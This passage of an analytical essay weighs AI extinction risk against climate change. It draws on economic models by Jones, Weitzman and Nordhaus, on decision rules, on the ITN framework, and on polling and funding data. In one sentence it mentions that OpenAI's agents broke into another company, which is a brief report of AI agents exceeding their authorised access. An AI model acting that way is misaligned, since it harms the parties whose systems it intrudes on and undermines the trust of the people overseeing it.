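Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. With a 1% risk over the next two decades and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

His full model gives much larger numbers. It assumes that money can remove at most half of a 1% risk over ten years, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, or 29.5% if the model also counts one future generation. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and put the minimum at 1% of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year.

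But Jones says the best amount to spend would be zero if the risk were 0.1%. With his other assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above roughly 0.25%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI extinction by 2050 at 0.03%, which is below that cut-off, while AI experts put it at 1.1%, which is above it. When Jones ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

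The weakest number in the model is how much a dollar of safety research reduces the risk of extinction. Nobody has measured this, and Jones's figures for it are assumptions.

He says his framework could also cover climate change, but it is poorly suited to it. Using Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 would produce a recommendation to spend nothing, because the model counts only the chance of extinction, whereas the economic case for cutting emissions rests on damage that is nearly certain.

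Governments usually set the monetary value of a life by what people would pay for safety, and poor people can pay less. A careless analysis would therefore give a heat death in Pakistan less weight than one in Texas, although poor, hot countries have done the least to cause the warming.

### Can the worst case decide everything?

An analysis built around the most likely warming may miss most of the danger. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued this using 22 published studies of climate sensitivity. On average they gave a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 7°C of warming. He then added the carbon that a warmer world releases from permafrost and soils. With no feedbacks at all, a doubling would cause about 1.2°C. With feedbacks of total strength g, it causes

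S = 1.2 / (1 − g)

For a sensitivity of 3°C, g is 0.6. Weitzman added 0.067 to g for the released carbon, which raises a sensitivity of 3°C to only 3.6°C but raises 7°C to 11.5°C, because 1 − g is already small at 7°C. He estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

Those probabilities are out of date, because the IPCC has since narrowed its estimate of climate sensitivity and now considers values above 5°C very unlikely. But Weitzman's general argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. Nobody has observed an extreme outcome, so people can't learn how likely one is from experience, as they do with ordinary outcomes. This leaves a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. Under his "dismal theorem", the expected loss can then be infinite.

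Weitzman put a finite value on survival to avoid an infinite answer, but that value largely determines the result. If survival is worth 1,000 times what people consume, even a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe justifies giving up about 83% of consumption to prevent it.

Nordhaus replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) with a simplified version of the theorem. Let c be what people have left to consume after a disaster, α how sharply their suffering grows as c approaches zero, and k how quickly the probability falls as c approaches zero. The expected loss is finite only if

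α < k + 2

A fat tail makes the loss infinite only if it is fat enough relative to how much people dread ruin. For example, the loss is finite when α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite when α = 3.5 and k = 1.

Nordhaus also thought the theorem's assumptions led to absurd choices. Under Weitzman's assumptions about suffering, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in a number with a million zeros. Nobody behaves like that, and Nordhaus preferred to treat ruin as extremely but not infinitely bad.

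He also cited empirical evidence. Records of the ancient climate set an upper limit on climate sensitivity, though a fairly high one, and past collapses in consumption weren't extreme enough to make the expected loss infinite. He concluded that there was no "loaded gun" so far, but accepted that extreme events are sometimes extremely important. His economic evidence is weaker, because no country in the consumption records went through 4°C of warming, and a catastrophe that ended civilisation would have left no economic statistics.

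Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared much more about the simple ideas behind his approach than its technicalities. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks the two economists disagreed more about which possibilities should count in a decision than about the evidence.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other disasters but thought climate change much more critical, and admitted that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He compared climate change in detail only with genetically modified crops and asteroids, which worried him less because people know more about them. Evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes, and astronomers know how often large asteroids hit. By that standard AI should now rank above climate change, because climate scientists have ice cores and thermometers, while nobody has ever observed a machine more intelligent than people.

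However, society couldn't act on the most extreme arguments for both causes at once. It would spend 83% of consumption on climate change in Weitzman's example and 15.8% of output on AI in Jones's model, which would leave about 1% for food, housing and everything else. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that such calculations go wrong because they consider each catastrophe alone. Even if preventing each one would be worth its cost on its own, society shouldn't necessarily prevent them all. Paying to prevent one leaves less to spend on the others, so governments have to consider them together.

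### Rules that avoid exact probabilities

If nobody trusts the probabilities, a government could choose the policy with the least bad worst case. This rule, called maximin, doesn't help rank AI against climate change, because the worst case for both is that everyone dies. It could also forbid almost anything. Weitzman raised the same worry about his own argument, asking whether a precautionary principle taken too literally would "freeze all progress". He pointed out that possible remedies for climate change, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, have worst cases too.

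Another rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret, which is the difference between the loss under a policy and the loss under the best choice in hindsight. Suppose that leaving AI unrestricted causes a loss of 100 units if AI is dangerous and none if it's safe. Suppose also that effective restrictions prevent the whole loss if AI is dangerous, but cause a loss of 5 units, in medicines and growth, if it's safe. The greatest regret is 100 units without restrictions and 5 with them, so the rule favours restrictions.

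No probability appears in that reasoning, but the choice still implies one. With a probability p that AI is dangerous, restrictions have the lower expected cost when

100p > 5(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 4.8%. A government that restricts AI on grounds of regret is acting as if it believed the danger was at least that likely. If it believed the chance was one in a million, most people would think the restrictions a mistake.

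Precaution is easier to defend for emissions because burning less coal also gives people cleaner air, even if a government has overestimated the danger of climate change. AI policies can have the same advantage. For example, requiring companies to protect their models from theft makes sense even to someone who thinks AI could never cause extinction.

### Which problem is more urgent?

Climate change is urgent because carbon dioxide accumulates. The IPCC estimates that every trillion tonnes adds about 0.45°C, and people emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so a year of delay adds nearly 0.02°C that will last for centuries unless somebody removes the gas. The harm comes much later than the emissions, so waiting to act until the deaths are obvious would be far too late. Bressler estimates that a million tonnes emitted in 2020 will cause five deaths between 2046 and 2050, and 40 between 2096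 and 2100.

Because climate change is slow, governments can see the planet warming and adjust their policies, and Weitzman thought it might offer more chances to correct course than some other disasters. He also pointed out that carbon is hard to remove from the air, and that money spent on clean technology is hard to recover if some of it turns out to have been unnecessary. Wasting money is the smaller mistake, but some economists argued for starting slowly to avoid it.

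With AI, waiting may do no harm until some unknown date, after which it may be too late. Estimates of that date vary widely. In December 2024, Hinton guessed it would fall between 2028 and 2043, and AI researchers surveyed that month gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. The median sceptic in the 2023 debate didn't expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450.

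Suppose that learning to control such systems takes ten years of research. If they arrive in 2042, the research has to start by 2032, but if they arrive in 2028, it should have started in 2018. Planning for the date by which the systems are 50% likely to have arrived means accepting an even chance of being late, so a careful planner would choose an earlier date. That makes AI urgent even for people who think 2042 is about right.

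Starting too early also has a drawback, because researchers can't test methods on systems that don't exist. Someone studying AI safety in 2016 couldn't experiment on ChatGPT, and work done today may not apply to whatever people build in 2042. This is a reason to build up the research gradually, but not to wait for a firm date, since there may never be one.

Jones's model gives a rough idea of how much the date should matter. The best level of spending is 16.9% of GDP a year if the danger comes in five years, and 10.2% if it comes in 20. The annual figure is lower for the later date because the spending can be spread over more years. Changing the date affects spending much less than changing the probability does.

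Hinton's claim that AI risk is more urgent than climate change is reasonable for anyone who thinks dangerous AI is likely within about twenty years. For someone who accepts the sceptics' estimate of 2450, climate change is far more urgent, because emissions do lasting damage every year.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Urgency and expected deaths describe the whole problem, while a donor wants to know what one more dollar would do. Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed a framework for this around 2013, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. Owen Cotton-Barratt produced a numerical version in late 2014, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours uses. It splits the good that an extra dollar does into importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order:

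good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The intermediate terms cancel. An extra million dollars increases funding by 50% for a problem that receives two million dollars, but by only 0.0001% for one that receives a trillion, so neglected problems score higher.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* converts each factor into points, with two extra points for every tenfold difference, so that users can add instead of multiply. This table applies those scales to both problems. The tractability scores and the assumed AI safety spending of $100 million to $1 billion a year are only illustrations.

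| Factor | Climate change | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 12 (Ord's 0.1%) | 13 (superforecasters' 0.38%) to 16 (Ord's 10%) |
| Neglectedness | 0 (over $100 billion a year) | 4 to 6 |
| Tractability | 6 (doubling effort solves 10%) | 0 (solves 0.01%) to 4 (solves 1%) |
| Total | 18 | 17 to 26 |

If AI scores 26 points, a dollar spent on it would do 10,000 times as much good as one spent on climate change, but if it scores 17, the dollar would do about a third as much. Tractability, which nobody can measure for AI, accounts for four of the nine points between those totals, more than either of the other factors. 80,000 Hours says it doesn't believe real differences are as large as 10,000-fold, and it treats a gap of three points or less as a close call.

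The importance scores also contain a moral judgement. The 80,000 Hours scale treats removing a 1% risk of extinction as equivalent to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. If only people alive today count, removing that risk is worth perhaps three billion years in total, so the equivalence makes sense only if future generations count for a great deal. 80,000 Hours says that it takes that view and that people with different values can define importance differently.

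The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight. A problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it, and 80,000 Hours says that neglect is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for neglecting the problem. The comparison also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. "Climate change" is a huge category that includes trillion-dollar power systems, while "extinction from AI" is narrow. If a donor compared AI safety with a neglected part of climate research, such as how societies would cope with 4°C of warming, much of AI's advantage would disappear.

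### Where should the next billion go?

Hinton's point that people know how to stop climate change is a reason to spend on climate, because a donor can estimate the result. On Bressler's hotter path, preventing 4,434 tonnes of emissions saves one life by 2100. If cutting a tonne costs $100, that is about $443,000 per life, and a billion dollars saves around 2,250 people. On the 2.4°C path, the same money saves about half as many.

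To match 2,250 lives, a billion dollars of AI research would have to lower the probability of extinction by

2,250 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1 in 3.6 million

Suppose a successful research programme would halve the 0.38% risk of extinction from AI that superforecasters estimated. Success would save an expected 15.6 million lives, so a billion-dollar attempt would be worthwhile even if it had only a 1 in 7,000 chance of succeeding.

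But nobody could check whether the money had reduced the risk by one in 3.6 million. The money might even have increased the risk, since research that makes AI more reliable can also help companies sell more powerful systems sooner. A climate donor faces much less doubt about whether the effect is good or bad. The result of the calculation also depends on a small chance of a vast benefit, which is what Nordhaus objected to in the asteroid example. A chance of 1 in 7,000 is far less extreme than his, but a donor who distrusts such reasoning can sensibly choose the 2,250 lives.

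Research on AI risk has additional value because no remedy is known. Even a failed experiment helps, since it may stop a company from relying on a useless safeguard. 80,000 Hours counts this value of information as a reason to explore neglected problems, which may turn out to be easier than anyone thought. Building another wind farm teaches engineers much less. However, the argument gives little support to other spending on AI risk, such as advertisements about its dangers. It also supports research into the worst climate outcomes, which would cost much less than building power plants.

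Where the next dollar should go depends on how much good it would do, not only on which risk is larger. If nothing could be done about AI, even a 10% risk of extinction would be no reason to spend money on it. If research does work, extra money still does less good as good projects and trained people run out. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of resources solves about the same amount of the problem, so an extra dollar does a tenth as much good once spending has grown tenfold. An AI safety programme that was ten times as good a use of money as climate work would then lose that advantage if its budget grew tenfold, even if the risk of extinction hadn't changed much.

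## Does concern about AI take attention from climate change?

Concern about AI probably hasn't taken much money or worry away from climate change so far, although hardly anyone has tested this directly. The effect on political attention is harder to judge. Climate change gets less attention from politicians and newspapers than it did a few years ago, but the decline seems to have started before warnings about AI extinction became common, and the usual explanations are wars and the cost of living.

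### Who thinks AI is a distraction?

After the one-sentence statement of May 2023, four AI researchers (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues) argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that making extinction from AI a global priority would probably distract people from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. They reason that governments can pass only so many laws a year, that academics can't study every danger, and that people copy one another in deciding what to pay attention to. They don't want research on extinction to stop. One of the four is a vice president at Google, so the disagreement isn't simply between the AI industry and its critics.

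Some critics of concern about AI compare it with asteroids, which society spends little on deflecting because a collision is unlikely and the money would have to come from more pressing problems, such as climate change. But the comparison works only if extinction from AI is about as unlikely as a collision, and few forecasters think it is. Even the superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament thought extinction from AI was almost 100 times as likely as extinction from all natural causes together.

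In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, Sasha Luccioni, then climate lead at Hugging Face, called it misleading to put AI extinction on a level with pandemics and climate change, because the latter two were already affecting millions of people. The statement she was criticizing doesn't mention climate change. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan wrote that catastrophic climate change had "very likely already begun" and asked whether AI was equally pressing. Before ChatGPT was released, Postma and Postma (2021) wrote in *Can AI Help to Avert the Environmental Great Filter?* that using AI against climate change should take priority over fears that AI would supersede humanity.

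The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion of AI's present and future dangers "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" Most people in this debate argue about whether concern about extinction distracts from biased algorithms or lost jobs, and they only occasionally mention climate change.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. For example, critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the worry. The same approach works for climate change. A critic who blames extinction warnings for weakening support for climate action would have to show that support fell, that AI was the cause, and that people were reacting to the warnings rather than to chatbots and job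 losses.

### Do people run out of worry?

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in psychology holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new fear displaces an old one. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* distinguishes this from a "finite pool of attention", in which people who give more attention to one threat give less to others.

Covid offered a natural experiment because it gave almost everyone a new worry at once. In early results published in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020) found that as attention to Covid and worry about it rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them did not.

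Covid also closed schools and killed people's relatives, which AI hasn't done. If the pandemic didn't reduce worry about climate change, warnings about AI probably won't. The drop in attention to climate change is less reassuring, because a parliament with a full timetable may not pass a climate law even if its members are still worried.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States, with some in Britain. One group saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

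The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

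These experiments don't show whether warnings about AI reduce concern about climate change. Hoes and Gilardi list "importance of other societal issues" as a measure, but their article gives no result for it. If climate change was one of those issues, someone could check for an effect in their public data.

Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor substitute for three years of news. Participants rated each concern separately, so they could report being very worried about everything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers this debate, concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but do not show what happens to funding, regulation and the political agenda.

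### Why has climate change slipped down the agenda?

Members of the US Congress have issued markedly fewer press releases mentioning climate change since 2022, according to an Inside Climate News count cited in Breakthrough Journal's *The Climate Hushing Is Coming from Inside the House*. The Jakarta Post's *The global retreat from climate alarmism* (2026) cites a Washington Post analysis in which media mentions of climate change in 2025 were the lowest since March 2022. Both articles are opinion pieces by people who wanted less alarm about the climate, but the counts come from news organisations.

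Breakthrough Journal attributes the silence on climate change to inflation, interest rates, energy prices and the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. In ABC News' *The Earth is sizzling, but climate isn't a hot topic for Democrats* (2026), published in August, the Associated Press similarly explained that voters find affordability more pressing. BusinessGreen's *Wars and cost of living have pushed climate change off the priority* (2026) blamed wars and the cost of living in November, during the UN climate summit in Antalya.

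Concern about AI is also unlikely to have started the decline in attention to climate change, because few politicians were talking about extinction from AI in 2022. Warnings about AI may have added to the decline since then, but the members of Congress who spent an hour with Hinton wouldn't necessarily have spent it on emissions otherwise.

AI was also the unavoidable topic at New York Climate Week in September, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. But people there were mostly discussing electricity. Jennifer Morgan, a former head of Greenpeace, says in KSL's *World leaders in New York to grapple with climate* that AI is in some ways becoming more vilified in climate talks than the fossil fuel industry, which "has always been good at deflection". If she's right, concern about the power stations that supply AI, rather than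 about extinction, draws some attention away from coal, oil and gas.

The same anger could help climate campaigners. Morgan says data centres get the attention of people who aren't otherwise very worried about the climate, since they may see a new one from their kitchen window. One campaigner told reporters that her monthly electricity bill had gone up by $200.

### What does the public fear?

In the summer of 2024 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list, without suggestions, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 58% would name climate change and 9% AI. Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction would be named by 42%, pandemics by 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events by 25%.

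Two years later, American polls that asked only about AI gave a very different impression. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from mid-September. Seventeen per cent called it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

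| Poll | What people had to do | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Name three likely causes of extinction, unprompted | 58% | 9% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Pick up to three from a list | 38% | 17% |
| Politico, US, September 2026 | Rate the risk that AI destroys humanity | – | 63% at least moderate |

These results can all be right. Suppose a woman gives climate change a 20% chance of ending humanity, nuclear war 15%, a pandemic 10% and AI 5%. If a pollster asks her to name three causes, she leaves AI out. If another asks about AI alone, she may well call the risk moderate. She would then be among the 91% in the first poll and the 63% in the last.

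Prompting also matters. AI did better on YouGov's list than in the unprompted survey, even though YouGov's respondents seem to have picked only about two items each. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but fear looking silly.

The polls also come from different countries and years. Since the British survey, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company and the heads of AI companies have asked for a slowdown, so more than 9% might name AI today. Nobody can tell from these polls how much of the difference comes from the news and how much comes from the question asked.

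The strength of the wording also affects the answers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. That was the lowest figure for any risk on the list, compared with 73% for hacking and 65% for lost jobs. It is close to the 37% in the Politico poll who called the risk significant or almost certain, so the share of Americans who are seriously worried is probably closer to a third than two-thirds.

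Limiting people to three answers can make concerns seem to compete when they don't. In the British survey, Reform UK voters tended to be the most likely to name AI. Rethink Priorities thinks this may just be because fewer of them named climate change, which left room for another answer.

Rating questions don't show which concern people put first, because people can rate everything as important. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and most said the same about minimising environmental harm from AI. AXA's survey did force a choice, and the public still ranked climate change first even as AI rose to second. So fear of AI has grown without replacing fear of climate change, at least in that ranking.

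None of this is evidence about the risks themselves. Most Britons, for example, consider climate change one of the most likely causes of human extinction, which would surprise climate scientists.

### How much money goes to each?

Philanthropy is the easiest category to compare. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to cut emissions in 2024, about 2.1% of all giving worldwide. For AI safety, a scenario model called *AI safety philanthropic capital* starts from $0.41 billion a year. Climate philanthropy is therefore roughly 30 to 45 times larger.

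The AI figure is rough. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the main donors, warns that its numbers are often best guesses and that some grants may appear twice. But the individual amounts reported there and elsewhere are consistent with a total of a few hundred million dollars for the field. The *Bulletin* reports that the funder Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts another funder's AI grants that year at $34 million.

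If donors had put the $0.41 billion they gave to AI safety into climate work instead, climate philanthropy would have been 2–4% larger. The actual loss is likely smaller, because much of the money comes from donors who care specifically about AI or extinction, and many of them would probably have chosen a cause other than climate.

Climate giving also grew while concern about AI was growing. ClimateWorks' *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* reports $6 billion in 2024, apparently from foundations only, up 30% from 2023 and more than double the 2020 figure. Giving might have grown faster without the concern about AI, and these figures end before the alarms of 2026.

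The balance could change soon. The AI funding model projects a large jump in funding within a year, and draws on an estimate that donors have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37–100 billion in giving a year. Only part of that would go to AI safety, and climate groups could also gain if they persuaded the new donors.

Spending on climate and AI safety is much harder to compare outside philanthropy, because there is no reliable total for what governments and AI companies spend on safety. Rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for climate action in developing countries, a goal the OECD tracks, and venture capitalists put $26 billion into climate technology in the first half of 2026, according to Newsroom America. Comparing either number with $0.41 billion of donations would make AI safety look extremely neglected, but it would leave out government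 and company spending. The AI companies' joint fund with philanthropists has just over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, but most of the companies' safety work happens in-house.

Any shift of talent from climate work to AI safety is even harder to measure. A machine learning researcher who left AI safety would probably work on other AI rather than on climate change. Economists, lawyers and civil servants could work on either problem, so if climate policy is losing people to AI safety, they are more likely to come from these professions.

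### How do AI and climate change affect each other?

AI makes climate change worse by using electricity, and this is the best-measured link between the two. Physics World's *Is our embrace of AI naive*, an opinion article, says AI already uses 5% of American electricity and will use 15% by 2028. Those figures look too high for AI alone. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all US data centres, including those used for other purposes, consumed 4.4% in 2023, and projected 6.7–12% by 2028.

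The share is smaller worldwide. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity and that generating it released roughly 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is less than 0.5% of human emissions. The agency expected data centres' electricity use to more than double by 2030, and Microsoft, Google and Meta have all reported rising emissions.

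Richards and colleagues called AI's emissions minuscule and expected better efficiency to help contain them. So far they are right about AI's share of global emissions, but the growth in AI's emissions has made them sound complacent. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said in September 2026 that "energy-guzzling" AI was driving up pollution from coal, oil and gas.

AI could also cut emissions, for example by helping to run power grids and factories more efficiently. The International Energy Agency projected that wide use of existing AI applications could save 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, nearly three times what data centres would emit in its fastest-growth case. The agency warned that nothing guaranteed such wide use, and people often use more energy services when they become cheaper. A writer in Physics World says solving the climate crisis doesn't require AI, because people have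 known for decades that they must phase out fossil fuels. Phasing them out is indeed the main remedy, though a better-run grid would make it cheaper.

Demand from data centres also affects climate investment. Nuclear, geothermal, wind and solar companies have signed contracts with technology companies, and climate venture capital rose 55% from the year before, to $26 billion. But investment in carbon management and low-carbon fuels fell sharply, according to Newsroom America. Investors may be moving towards whatever can power a data centre, which would be a more concrete diversion of climate money than any caused by fear of extinction. The totals alone can't show that data centres are the reason for the shift.

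The remaining links are conjecture. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI could make other existential risks worse. For example, false information produced with AI might turn voters against a climate treaty. The paper presents this as only a first step that still needs estimates of likelihood.

Climate change might make AI harder to control. Slowing AI development would need cooperation between the United States and China, and governments dealing with failed harvests, migration and expensive fuel may trust one another less. António Guterres told the UN in September that the climate crisis fuels instability, but nobody has measured how climate change affects the chances of an AI agreement. Shared disasters sometimes bring governments together. The wars that overshadowed the Antalya summit would also make an AI treaty difficult even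 if the climate were stable.
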